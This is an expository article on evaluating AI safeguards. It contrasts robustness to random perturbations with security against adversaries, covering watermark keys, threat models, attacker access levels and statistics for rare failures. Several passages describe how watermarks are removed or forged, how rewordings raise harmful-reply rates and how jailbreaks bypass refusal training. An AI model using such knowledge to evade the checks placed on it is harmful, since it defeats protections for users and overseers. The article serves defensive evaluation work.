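# Random-Perturbation Robustness and Adversarial Security in Safeguard Evaluations

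## What robustness and security mean

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to prevent or reveal misuse of an AI system. For example, refusal training adjusts a language model to decline harmful requests. A filter is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs, and a watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output that lets a program recognise that output later. Evaluators can test any of these safeguards by randomly disturbing its inputs or outputs thousands of times and counting the failures, or by having someone study how it works and try to defeat it. Since at least 2001, researchers on digital watermarking have been trying to distinguish the two properties behind these tests, and they have formally defined both.

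### The parts of a watermarking system

Kalker (2008), in *Past and Future of Digital Watermarking*, describes two receivers of a watermarked signal, a person who should notice nothing unusual and a machine that recovers the hidden data. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, divides a watermarking system into an embedder, a channel and an extractor. The embedder hides a message in a piece of content, such as a photograph. The content then passes through a noisy channel, which in practice means that people compress, crop and repost it. The extractor, also called the detector or decoder, tries to recover the message.

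Some watermarks are multi-bit and carry a readable message, such as a user account number. Others are zero-bit, meaning the detector only establishes whether the mark is present. It runs a statistical test, computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked content but also flags more unmarked content by mistake. Fernandez notes that at Facebook's scale of billions of uploads a day, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false detections daily.

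In most classical designs, the embedder and the detector share a key, a secret value without which nobody should be able to find or forge the mark. Fernandez describes a watermark for language models that uses such a key. Before the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), the watermarking program combines the last few tokens with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can rebuild them and check whether the text contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

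Image watermarking uses the key at a similar point. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) divides embedding into three steps. The first turns the image into a list of numbers, the second mixes the secret signal into those numbers, and the third turns them back into an image. Only the second step depends on the key, so anyone who knows the design can compute the numbers for any marked image and needs only the secret to control the watermark.

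### Kalker's two definitions

Most later work starts from the definitions of robustness and security that Ton Kalker gave in *Considerations on watermarking security* (2001), which also warned against careless analogies with cryptography. *Application of Steganography for Anonymity through the Internet* (Bahi, Couchot and colleagues, 2018) reproduces both definitions. Kalker defines robust watermarking as creating a communication channel inside the original content. The marking must spoil the content as little as possible, and the channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry reliably, must decline "as a smooth function of the degradation of the marked content".

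A watermark can survive light cropping and still not degrade smoothly as the cropping gets heavier. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, measured how much capacity several recent image watermarks keep as more of the image is cropped. Meta's PixelSeal went from 233 bits with 90% of the image left to 228 at 80% and 216 at 70%. Adobe's TrustMark went from 69 bits to 54 and then to 1.6 at the same levels. A test that stopped at 80% would have missed TrustMark's loss of nearly all its capacity at 70%.

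Kalker defines security as the inability of unauthorised users to access the raw watermarking channel, whether to remove, detect and estimate, write or modify its bits. "Raw" means that the definition concerns the physical presence of the bits, not their meaning. In his 2008 slides, Kalker describes cryptography as obscuring what bits mean and the watermark as the pipe that carries them. His example is a DVD whose watermark holds one of four copying permissions. Anyone may read the permission, but the system fails if someone changes it.

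The harm from each of the four operations depends on how the watermark is used. *Collusion Issue in Video Watermarking*, by Doërr and Dugelay, gives several examples. When a watermark identifies the customer who leaked a film, forging it could frame an innocent person, while reading it does little harm. In secret communication, an attacker succeeds just by detecting the mark. In authentication, an attacker gains nothing by removing the mark, because the recipient discards content without it.

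*Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) draws a distinction between unreliable and insecure channels that matches the two definitions. An unreliable channel may deliver a bit incorrectly, usually for a natural reason such as noise. On an insecure channel, an adversary may read or alter the bits, even if the channel otherwise delivers every bit as sent. Better error correction makes a channel more reliable but not more secure.

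Robustness can even make a watermark's secret key easier to guess. Kalker points out that a good cipher responds discontinuously, so a key that is wrong by a single bit produces useless output. A robust watermark has to respond continuously because it must still work when the content has shifted a little, so a nearly correct key often works too. Cox and colleagues likewise note that attackers need only a close enough estimate of the secret. But robustness and security do not always conflict. In *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, Bas and Furon compared two ways of embedding a mark and found that the one more robust to random noise also had the key that was harder to guess.

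### Why intention does not mark the boundary

Motive does not separate robustness from security, although some definitions rely on it. Kalker's 2008 slides describe robustness as resistance to non-malevolent processing and security as a matter of intentional attacks, and Fernandez also defines security by intention. Cayre and colleagues had already explained the problem with this distinction. People compress images both to save space and to destroy watermarks. The operation and its effect on the detector are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who has only the compressed image cannot tell whether it was attacked.

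Cayre and colleagues count ordinary processing (compression, filtering, added noise, geometric changes) under robustness, even when someone does it on purpose. An attacker can use such processing to remove enough of the watermark signal's energy to prevent detection, jam the hidden channel, or shift the content so that the detector checks the wrong location. In their account, security concerns the intentional attacks that remain once a watermark is robust to this processing.

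Doërr and Dugelay also begin with motive, but they add a more useful criterion, which is whether the attacker learns anything. They contrast a customer who blindly compresses a picture with an attacker who collects a database of marked documents to see whether they leak information about the watermarking process. The customer would do the same thing to any watermark, whereas the attacker learns about one particular system and can use that knowledge to forge watermarks as well as remove them.

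Random-perturbation robustness is how well a safeguard keeps working under changes drawn without regard to how it works. Adversarial security is how well it withstands someone who learns about it and acts on what they have learned. An evaluator can apply this distinction without guessing at motives. Compression at a standard setting falls under robustness, even when it is deliberate. If a person tries forty generic edits against a detector and keeps the one that fools it, that falls under security, because the person used the detector's responses to choose the edit.

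Li and Memon, in *Security Models of Digital Watermarking*, complain that much of the literature models the attacker as a source of random noise. They argue that a watermark's surviving such noise doesn't show that it will survive untested kinds of noise or a clever attacker's carefully designed modifications. They cite a public contest, Break Our Watermarking System, as evidence that a capable attacker with access to a detector can remove marks fairly easily, even without knowing how the embedding works.

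Researchers still use the two terms inconsistently. Bahi and colleagues, who adopt Kalker's wording, also write that security "encompasses robustness and intentional attacks", which makes a watermark that fails under ordinary compression insecure as well. This broader definition has some merit, since the owner loses the watermark whether or not someone attacked it. But "secure" then covers two kinds of test, and a reader cannot tell from the word which kind was run.

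Researchers also disagree about whether attacks that bypass or reuse the hidden channel are security attacks. In a copy attack, someone estimates the mark in one image and pastes it into another. Kalker treats this as unauthorised writing, and Doërr and Dugelay also count it as a security attack. Cayre and colleagues exclude it from their theory because they consider it a fault in the surrounding protocol, which a designer can avoid by making the mark depend on the image.

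### Kerckhoffs's principle, and a second division

Anyone who claims that a system is secure needs to state what they assume the adversary does not know. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that nobody can realistically keep an encryption method secret for years. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore to assume that the adversary knows the whole design and lacks only the key. Cayre and colleagues stress that the principle does not oblige designers to publish anything. They argue that nobody should rely on an undisclosed method, because nobody can measure the protection it gives. Kalker's slides include an argument for secrecy, that it might make up for the immaturity of watermarking, and an argument against it, that "uncertain security is worse than weak security".

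Gesny and Giboulot take the principle literally. In their scenario, a company marks every image its users generate with the user's identity, and an attacker wants to put another user's identity on an image. A malicious employee, whom they name Kerckhoff, gives the attacker the entire system except the key. The attacker can then either work out the key or, without it, craft an image that the decoder, a neural network, misreads as carrying the other user's identity. Gesny and Giboulot criticize recent papers for treating these two attacks as a single problem called security, and they define each separately.

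Key security is how hard it is to estimate the secret key from what the adversary can observe. Watermarking papers generally call it "security". In Gesny and Giboulot's version, the attacker estimates the key from N independent marked images and uses the estimate to embed a chosen message in a new image. The system is secure for N observations if the true decoder then reads that message no more often, on average, than it would by chance. They express N as a multiple η of L, where L is how many numbers the decoder extracts from an image. This simplifies older measures of how much observations leak about a key.

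Adversarial robustness is how large a deliberately crafted change to an input must be to change the safeguard's decision. Gesny and Giboulot measure it as the average distance between the original image and the image altered by an attack that always succeeds. They call a decoder "ε-adversarial-robust" against a given attack when that average distance is at most ε, so a small ε means a weak system, and the figure holds only for that attack.

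They can also put a lower bound on the distance. A network with Lipschitz constant K magnifies a change in its input by at most a factor of K, so moving the output by a given amount takes an input change of at least that amount divided by K. They report all three properties for three recent systems and for their own design, Secure Neural Watermarking.

| System | Capacity, undisturbed image (bits) | Capacity after heavy JPEG compression (bits) | Observations needed to find the key, as a multiple of L | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
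|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 240.5 | 224.4 | 1.00 | 1079 |
| VideoSeal | 224.7 | 209.0 | 1.00 | 595 |
| TrustMark | 61.1 | 49.1 | 1.01 | 120 |
| Secure Neural Watermarking | 686.0 | 642.5 | unlimited, against one method of estimation | not reported |

PixelSeal loses less than a tenth of its capacity under heavy compression, which is a good result for random-perturbation robustness, but it has no key. Gesny and Giboulot's figure of 1.00 is generous because it treats the decoder's last layer as if it were secret. The Lipschitz constants should be interpreted more cautiously because they are averages of local estimates over 100 images, and a high value removes a guarantee without proving that an attack succeeds. They also don't account for how far each system's output has to move before the decoded message changes, so the ranking among the three is rough. For comparison, Broken Arrows,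 a 2008 watermark that uses no neural network, has a constant of 1 by design.

The division matters in practice because the two kinds of successful attack give the attacker different abilities and require different remedies. An attacker who has the key can write any message into any image. A crafted input produces one altered image that serves one purpose, and the same alteration may fail on another image, system or model. An operator can replace a stolen key, although, as Doërr and Dugelay observe of watermarks in general, content already released does not benefit from later improvements. Replacing the key does not fix a weakness to crafted inputs, because that weakness lies in the decoding network, which a new key does not change.

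### Refusal-trained models and filters

Text watermarks with a secret key fit this three-way division directly. Refusal training and filters fit it less well. A filter most resembles a zero-bit detector, since many filters also compute a score and compare it with a threshold. But a watermark's owner embeds a signal in the content and later only has to detect it. A filter has no embedded signal to detect and must recognise harmful material that somebody else wrote, possibly with the filter in mind, so there is no hidden channel for Kalker's unauthorised user to access. The closest equivalent of removing a mark is a harmful request that gets through, and the closest equivalent of forging one is a harmless request that the filter blocks.

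Random-perturbation robustness carries over to safeguards with little change. It is the share of harmful requests that a model still declines, or a filter still stops, after typing errors, layout changes or rewordings that nobody chose for their effect on the safeguard. Kalker's smooth decline needs some adjustment, because a single refusal is yes-or-no and has no capacity in bits. The decline can be smooth only in the average over many requests, as the disturbance gets stronger.

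Adversarial robustness carries over in principle but is harder to measure for text. Gesny and Giboulot can measure a change to an image as a distance between pixel values. Text has no equally natural distance, because inserting "not" can reverse a request while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. The altered request must also still ask for the harmful thing; otherwise, letting it pass was correct. An evaluator can avoid measuring distance by allowing the adversary a fixed number of attempts and reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the safeguard fails. This rate does not measure the size of the smallest change that works.

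Key security fits least well, because there may be no key. Fernandez suggests that in watermarking with neural networks "the extractor weights can be seen as the secret key". Weights are the numbers a network learns in training. By the same reasoning, the weights of a refusal-trained model or a filter would be its key. Gesny and Giboulot reject this for watermarks because, under Kerckhoffs's principle, the adversary already has the network, so a system whose only secret is its network has no key security.

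Their position is the more useful one for evaluation. Their definition compares the attacker's success with that of a random guess, which presupposes a known set of keys from which the owner drew one at random. No such set exists for model weights, which come from a long training run. An operator also cannot replace weights quickly, and an open-weight model's weights are public from the start. Stolen weights do help an adversary, who can rehearse crafted requests on a private copy as often as they like, but each request still has to work on its own, so the theft is a matter of adversarial robustness. Some deployed safeguards do keep smaller secrets, such as a hidden instruction to the model or the exact threshold of a filter. An adversary can try to infer these from replies, much as one infers a key from marked images, but knowing a filter's threshold does not let them get every request through,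 whereas knowing a watermark key lets them defeat the watermark on every image.

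## Stating what is protected, what is secret and what the adversary can observe

An evaluator can't test the claim that a safeguard "is secure" without specifying the adversary. A watermark that withstands attacks by someone with ten marked images may fail against someone who owns the detector. The evaluator therefore starts by expanding the claim to state what the safeguard protects, what the adversary wants, knows and can observe, and what resources the adversary has.

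### Turning a policy into a testable claim

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) that AI developers start from their own usage policies. If a policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with a model, for example, the developer rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. A tester can then try to show that the safeguards fail to meet it. The institute also recommends that developers name the people they are worried about and state any assumptions they are making.

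*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated images, gives a fuller template. It describes a threat model in terms of the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. The main objectives are removing a watermark and forging one, though an attacker may first try to steal the model or extract a hidden key. Capabilities include computing power and the number of queries the attacker can make. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, uses similar headings.

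The forgery scenario that Gesny and Giboulot use shows how specific a claim can be. The attacker has the entire system except the key, along with N unaltered marked images made by independent users. At least one image comes from the user she wants to impersonate, but she does not know the string of bits that represents that user. She can also decode images without adding any noise. A tester who changed any of these conditions would be testing a different claim. For example, if the attacker had no image from that user, she could steal the key and still not know which string to write.

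### What an adversary can learn from watermarked content

Following cryptographic practice, Cayre and colleagues assess a system separately for each kind of data the adversary might hold. In their model, the owner draws a key at random and uses it to mark many items that carry different messages. They analyse three kinds of collected data and discuss detector access separately.

| What the adversary has | Usual name | Example | What it can reveal |
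|---|---|---|---|
| Marked items only | Watermarked-only attack | Pictures downloaded from a website | Regularities shared by items marked with the same key |
| Marked items and their messages | Known-message attack | Films whose copying status is public | How the mark changes when the message changes |
| Marked items and their originals | Known-original attack | Old films first sold without a watermark | The watermark signal itself, as the difference between the two versions |
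| A working detector | Oracle or sensitivity attack | A disc player that checks for a watermark | How the decision responds to inputs the adversary chooses |

In the known-original attack, the pirate already has a clean copy of a film. Cayre and colleagues explain that the pirate attacks the marked copy to get the key, which will work on other films for which no clean copy exists. They leave for later study adversaries who have only a poor version of the original, such as a thumbnail or a trailer, or who have several copies of one film that carry different messages.

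An adversary with a detector can choose what to test instead of relying on what the owner releases. The difficulty of the attack is then measured by the number of tries. Cayre and colleagues report that, for one common type of watermark, estimating the key takes about as many tries as there are numbers in the list extracted from the content. For the asymmetric designs known in 2005, which use different keys for embedding and detection, it takes about the square of that number. If the list held 10,000 numbers, the adversary would need roughly 10,000 tries for the common type and 100 million for the asymmetric designs.

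How a company deploys its watermark largely determines which of these situations applies. Gowal and colleagues compare three arrangements. If a company keeps the watermarking program internal, only its own staff have both the original and the marked version of an image. If it sells watermarking as a service, its customers have both. If it publishes the models, anyone can produce as many pairs as they like. A claim tested under the first arrangement therefore doesn't carry over to the others, even if the software is identical. Gowal and colleagues also recommend that a generator return exactly the same marked image when given the same prompt and random seed, so that nobody can collect differently marked copies and compare them.

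Researchers use the names of these attacks loosely, so an evaluator should also write out what the adversary has. Cayre and colleagues define the known-message attack as one in which the adversary knows the message in each marked item. Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues use the name in *Neural Watermarking* (2026) for an attack in which every item carries the same message. A shared message could make the adversary's work easier, because the part of the signal that depends on the message is the same in every image.

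### Access to a language model

People who test language models describe the adversary by how much access the adversary has to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access.

- **White-box access** means that the adversary has the model's architecture and weights. They can observe its internal states and calculate how its output would respond to small changes in the input. They can do all of this on their own computers, where the developer cannot see them.
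- **Black-box access with logits** means that the adversary can only send queries, but receives the model's scores or probabilities for every possible next token. The scores can show that a reworded request has brought the model closer to complying, even if it still refuses.
- **Generation-only access** means that the adversary sees the finished reply, or a filter's bare verdict. Two refusals may look identical although one was a much closer call.

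These levels of model access do not correspond one-to-one with the watermarking classes. An adversary can choose inputs at all three levels, which someone who only collects watermarked pictures never does, so the closest watermarking equivalent is access to a detector. People also collect language model outputs passively, for example by reading other people's published conversations, but none of the three levels describes this.

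An adversary with limited access may still know how the safeguard works. Nasr and colleagues assume throughout that the adversary knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they want to find out whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

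A product often combines several safeguards, and the adversary may have different access to each. Suppose a company runs an open-weight model behind a private filter. The adversary has white-box access to the model's refusal training but sees only the filter's verdicts. Claiming "black-box security" for the whole product would be misleading, because anyone can download the model and study its refusal training directly.

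### Why the key comes first

Before counting observations, an evaluator needs to know what the adversary is trying to estimate from them. All the watermarking classes assume a key that stays the same across observations. Gesny and Giboulot's formal definition of a watermarking system begins with a set of possible keys, each with its own embedding and decoding methods. An evaluator can ask the developer which value is secret, what set it came from and whether the operator can replace it. If the developer has no answer, the evaluator has no key security to measure but can still test random-perturbation robustness and adversarial robustness.

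Many text watermarks pass this first check because they use a secret key to alter next-token probabilities, as AIhub describes. Leading image watermarks often fail it. Gesny and Giboulot found that Meta's PixelSeal and VideoSeal and Adobe's TrustMark have no secret key at all, and concluded that these watermarks have no watermarking security. Even if the operators kept the decoder's last layer secret, an adversary with the rest of the system could work it out using only one more image than the number of values the layer takes as input.

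Tarhini and colleagues explain that robustness has received more attention than security because developers know how to train for it. The embedding and decoding networks are trained together on watermarked images that are altered during training, so they learn to embed and read watermarks that survive compression and cropping. Nobody yet knows how to write security into the training objective in the same way. Gesny and Giboulot add that the paper introducing TrustMark mentions neither security nor adversarial robustness, and that the SynthID-Image report is the only one of its type they know of that discusses watermarking security.

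The hidden keys that Gowal and colleagues mention are used to encode the payload, the message a watermark carries. Such a key can stop an outsider from reading a message or composing a valid one, but it does not by itself stop anyone from erasing the watermark or copying it to another image, because neither requires decoding the message. Gowal and colleagues address copying by other means, including training the system to tie each watermark to its image. Evaluators should therefore ask what a watermark's key controls.

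Tarhini and colleagues tested what the lack of a key means in practice for Meta's Watermark Anything Model, using 1,000 photographs. With access to the public embedder and detector, they removed the mark from about 75% of the images, with little visible damage. Without that access, and working from a single marked image, they removed the mark from about 80% of images carrying the same message, at similar quality. They could also forge the mark from one image, and the detector accepted every forgery. By their measure of image quality, these forgeries were only slightly worse than those made with full access (45.6 decibels against 46.2).

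This result weakens the idea that a company can make up for a missing key by keeping its detector private. However, Tarhini and colleagues had studied the public model before they tried the single-image attack, so they knew what kind of signal to look for. The experiment shows that someone who understands the design needs almost no observations, but not how someone who had never seen the design would fare.

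A developer of a keyless watermark can still truthfully claim that the mark survives a stated range of ordinary edits, or that it resisted a particular attack by someone with a particular kind of access. The developer can't claim security against an adversary who knows everything except the key, because without a key that adversary knows the whole scheme. The developer also can't recover from a leak by issuing a new key. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge a related limit for published models, whose marks they consider particularly easy to remove with crafted inputs.

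### Whether a hidden design counts as protection

Cayre and colleagues hold that nobody can measure how much protection a developer gets from keeping its design secret, and that an expert assessing a system should act as a pirate who has somehow obtained the algorithm. They support this with reasoning, not an experiment. An evaluator can calculate how likely someone is to guess a key drawn at random from a known set, but not how likely an employee is to leak a design or an outsider to reconstruct it. This supports giving a hidden design no credit in a security figure, though hiding it may still delay some adversaries.

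Developers tend to consider how many resources an attack would take. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make the most important attacks as difficult and resource-intensive as they can. Because SynthID-Image is proprietary, their main goal is to make black-box attacks computationally infeasible at scale, which they regard as more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the weights. They mention limiting how fast anyone can query the detector, giving the embedder only to trusted customers and updating the decoder when new attacks appear. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers of general-purpose AI also layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

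Some of these measures do not depend on secrecy. A query limit slows down even an adversary who knows the exact limit. If a detector allows 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries would take ten days, and one that needs 100 million would take more than 270 years. An adversary with a hundred accounts could divide both times by a hundred, so account bans matter, and they also work against people who know the rules. Evaluators can include such measures in a threat model as limits on the adversary's resources without departing from Kerckhoffs's principle.

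Quick updates help only after the operator has noticed an attack, and only where an update is possible. Gowal and colleagues can change their decoder at any time, but it must still recognise the old mark in images already in circulation. Developers cannot recall published weights either. Cayre and colleagues' objection applies most directly to private filters. A filter may stop harmful requests even when adversaries know how it works, and a tester who also knows can measure that protection. Any additional protection that depends on adversaries not knowing how the filter works could disappear suddenly.

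*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the objection by describing how a developer could estimate the effort needed to evade its safeguards. The hypothetical developer hires people to attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort they need, and enters the estimate into a model of how far the safeguards would reduce the risk from misuse. This quantifies the deterrent effect of safeguards that are known to be imperfect. But the estimate depends on what the hired attackers knew and on the methods available at the time. If they didn't know the safeguards' design, a leak would make the estimate obsolete. Because the developer is hypothetical, the example is evidence that developers can make such an argument, but not that any real safeguard is hard to evade.

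Evidence from deployed systems gives limited support to the developers. The UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a safeguard across many harmful requests, even against the best-defended systems. These findings are compatible with attacks becoming harder, but they rule out treating layered private safeguards as unbreakable. The benchmark results that Gowal and colleagues emphasise cannot settle the matter for watermarks, because they measure image quality and robustness to common edits, not the effort an attack requires.

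In practice, the two sides disagree less about testing than about what to claim afterwards. Gowal and colleagues say they prepare for stronger attacks than they expect to face, because resistance to someone with the weights also protects against someone without them. Cayre and colleagues want a similar test. An evaluator can test the safeguard against attackers who know its design and report that result as its strength. The evaluator can separately report any extra effort required of uninformed attackers, with a date and a description of what they knew. Testing in stages as the adversary learns more produces both results.

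### What the UK institute asks developers to document

The AI Security Institute published its full recommendations in February 2025 as *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, with a template of questions for developers. After stating its requirements, a developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. The institute divides these into system safeguards, which stop people who have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards, which keep dangerous people away from the model, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two kinds working over time. Refusal training is a system safeguard and an account ban is an access safeguard, so a developer has to show separately what each contributes.

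The developer then documents its evidence, which can include human testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards individually or in combination, results on existing datasets, and automated robustness tests. The institute wants outside parties either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. It also wants a plan for regular reassessment, because a safeguard that was adequate at launch may fail when new jailbreaks appear. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them.

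The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and need not be shared with everyone involved, and it suggests that developers might publish a redacted justification. This is consistent with Cayre and colleagues, who never asked designers to publish their methods. But if the redacted document omits what the testers knew, an outside reader cannot tell whether the safeguard resisted informed attackers or only uninformed ones. Developers can avoid this problem by stating how much the testers knew, which does not require disclosing the design.

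The institute said it expected to revise the principles as the field advanced, but in late November 2026 its research list still had only the February 2025 version. It published a follow-up in May 2025, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, to introduce the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

The principles don't cover protection against model theft, so a developer that follows them for a model with private weights is assuming that the weights stay private, and should state this assumption. If someone steals the weights, the adversary moves from generation-only to white-box access, and query limits and account bans don't apply to the stolen copy.

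## Measuring failures under random perturbation

An evaluator can measure random-perturbation robustness without an adversary. They first choose a distribution of perturbations, such as JPEG compression at quality settings between 50 and 90, or rewordings of harmful requests by a language model given no information about the safeguard. They then draw a sample from that distribution, count how often the safeguard fails, and report the failure rate with a confidence interval.

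The choice of distribution matters most, because a failure rate depends on both the safeguard and the distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from mathematical distributions over tokens and found that their estimates of how often a model misbehaves varied substantially from one such distribution to another. They present their results as "controlled reference measures", not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

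### What 1,000 trials without a failure can show

Suppose a safeguard completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its failure probability is p per trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

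A safeguard with a failure rate of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without failing. The true rate may be far lower than 0.3%, but a clean run of 1,000 trials can't show that. An evaluator who wants to rule out failure rates above one in a million needs about three million clean trials.

The same reasoning can show how many trials a test needs. Suppose an operator allows each account 1,000 attempts and wants at most a 1% chance that any attempt gets through. The failure rate must then be no higher than about 0.001% per attempt, and showing this takes roughly 300,000 trials without a failure.

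If the test produces failures, the evaluator can report an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. For 10 failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some researchers instead smooth their counts by adding half a failure and one trial, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This turns 0 in 1,000 into an estimate of 0.05%, which lets them calculate ratios between rates that would otherwise be zero. But 0.05% is a best guess, a sixth of the upper bound, so an evaluator should not present it as the worst case.

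All these figures assume independent trials. A test of 1,000 prompts that consists of 25 rewordings of each of 40 requests contains less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts, because rewordings of one request may succeed or fail together. In that case the evaluator should calculate the interval from the variation between the 40 requests.

### Repeated attempts and long messages

If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.1%, this probability is 1% for ten attempts and 63% for a thousand.

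A multi-bit watermark has the same problem within a single image, because one wrong bit makes the whole message wrong. Gesny and Giboulot give the example of PixelSeal, which hides 256 bits with a bit accuracy of 99.7%. The chance that all 256 bits are right is 0.997^256, or about 46%, so without error correction the decoder gets the message wrong about 54% of the time. Getting the whole message right 99% of the time would require a bit accuracy of about 99.996%.

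Error correction solves most of this problem by using some of the bits for redundancy. At 99.7% accuracy, each bit can in theory carry about 0.97 bits of reliable information, so the 256 bits could carry a message of about 248 bits with almost no errors. This is why Gesny and Giboulot report capacity and consider uncorrected bit accuracy a meaningless measure of performance.

The 54% figure also rests on the assumption that bit errors are independent. At 99.7% accuracy, an average image has 0.77 wrong bits. If those errors came in clusters of ten, only about 8% of images would contain any. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by counting wrong messages directly.

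Language models add another source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by giving five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one reply in which the model always picked its most likely next token and 10,000 randomly sampled replies. They had another model judge which replies were harmful.

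With one reply per request, Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3% of the requests harmfully and Llama-3.2-1B answered 16.6%. With 10,000 replies per request, the shares that received at least one harmful reply rose to 17.9% and 99.5%. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B after a few replies, but to more after 1,000. A comparison based on one reply per request can therefore misjudge which of two models is safer against persistent users.

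The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, it would report at least one harmful reply for about 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that on this model. Still, anyone who counts rare failures with an automated judge needs to check the flagged replies.

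Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million for the original request to 28% for the most effective rewording. An evaluator should report the average over all 25 rewordings as a robustness result. The maximum should be treated as a first indication of what an adversary could find, because picking the most effective rewording depends on the model's responses.

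### Three watermarks under ordinary edits

Gesny and Giboulot tested PixelSeal, VideoSeal and TrustMark on 10,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 MFlickr photographs. The table gives the capacity left per embedded bit, with the ImageNet figure first. A value of 1 means that every bit is decoded correctly, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than random guessing. This scale is stricter than accuracy, so a decoder that gets 89% of bits right has a capacity of only about 0.5.

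| Edit | PixelSeal | VideoSeal | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.61 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.49 |
| Contrast doubled | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Cropped to 60% | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Rotated by 90° | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

PixelSeal keeps at least 70% of its theoretical maximum capacity under every edit. VideoSeal withstands rotation but loses most of its capacity under heavy cropping, and TrustMark loses nearly all of its capacity under either cropping or rotation. TrustMark's five ImageNet results average about 0.5, which describes none of them well. An evaluator should report the results for each edit separately, or weight them by how often people make each edit.

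TrustMark's results also depended heavily on the test conditions. Under JPEG compression, it did best of the three watermarks on ImageNet and worst on MFlickr. Even on untouched images, its capacity was 0.98 in one test and 0.61 in the other. For the MFlickr test, Gesny and Giboulot set all three watermarks to the same strength and corrected the decoders' outputs for bias and correlation, so the images may not be the only reason for the gap. Chance is an unlikely explanation with samples this large. A confidence interval covers only sampling error under one set of conditions, so it does not account for differences like these.

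Only the images and hidden messages varied, so the edits were not random. The rotation result therefore applies only to 90-degree rotations, and a slight tilt would need its own test. Similar edits can also have very different effects. Flipping an image horizontally left TrustMark's capacity on MFlickr unchanged at 0.61, while rotating it reduced the capacity to almost nothing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

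Developers test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Several research groups have tried to estimate failure rates that are too low to show up in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and these probabilities vary widely between queries.

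Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability that a larger set of queries would contain. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that under certain conditions the top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. With 1,000 queries, for example, they can observe the top 0.1% directly and extrapolate to the top 0.001%, which a developer would expect to encounter among 100,000 queries.

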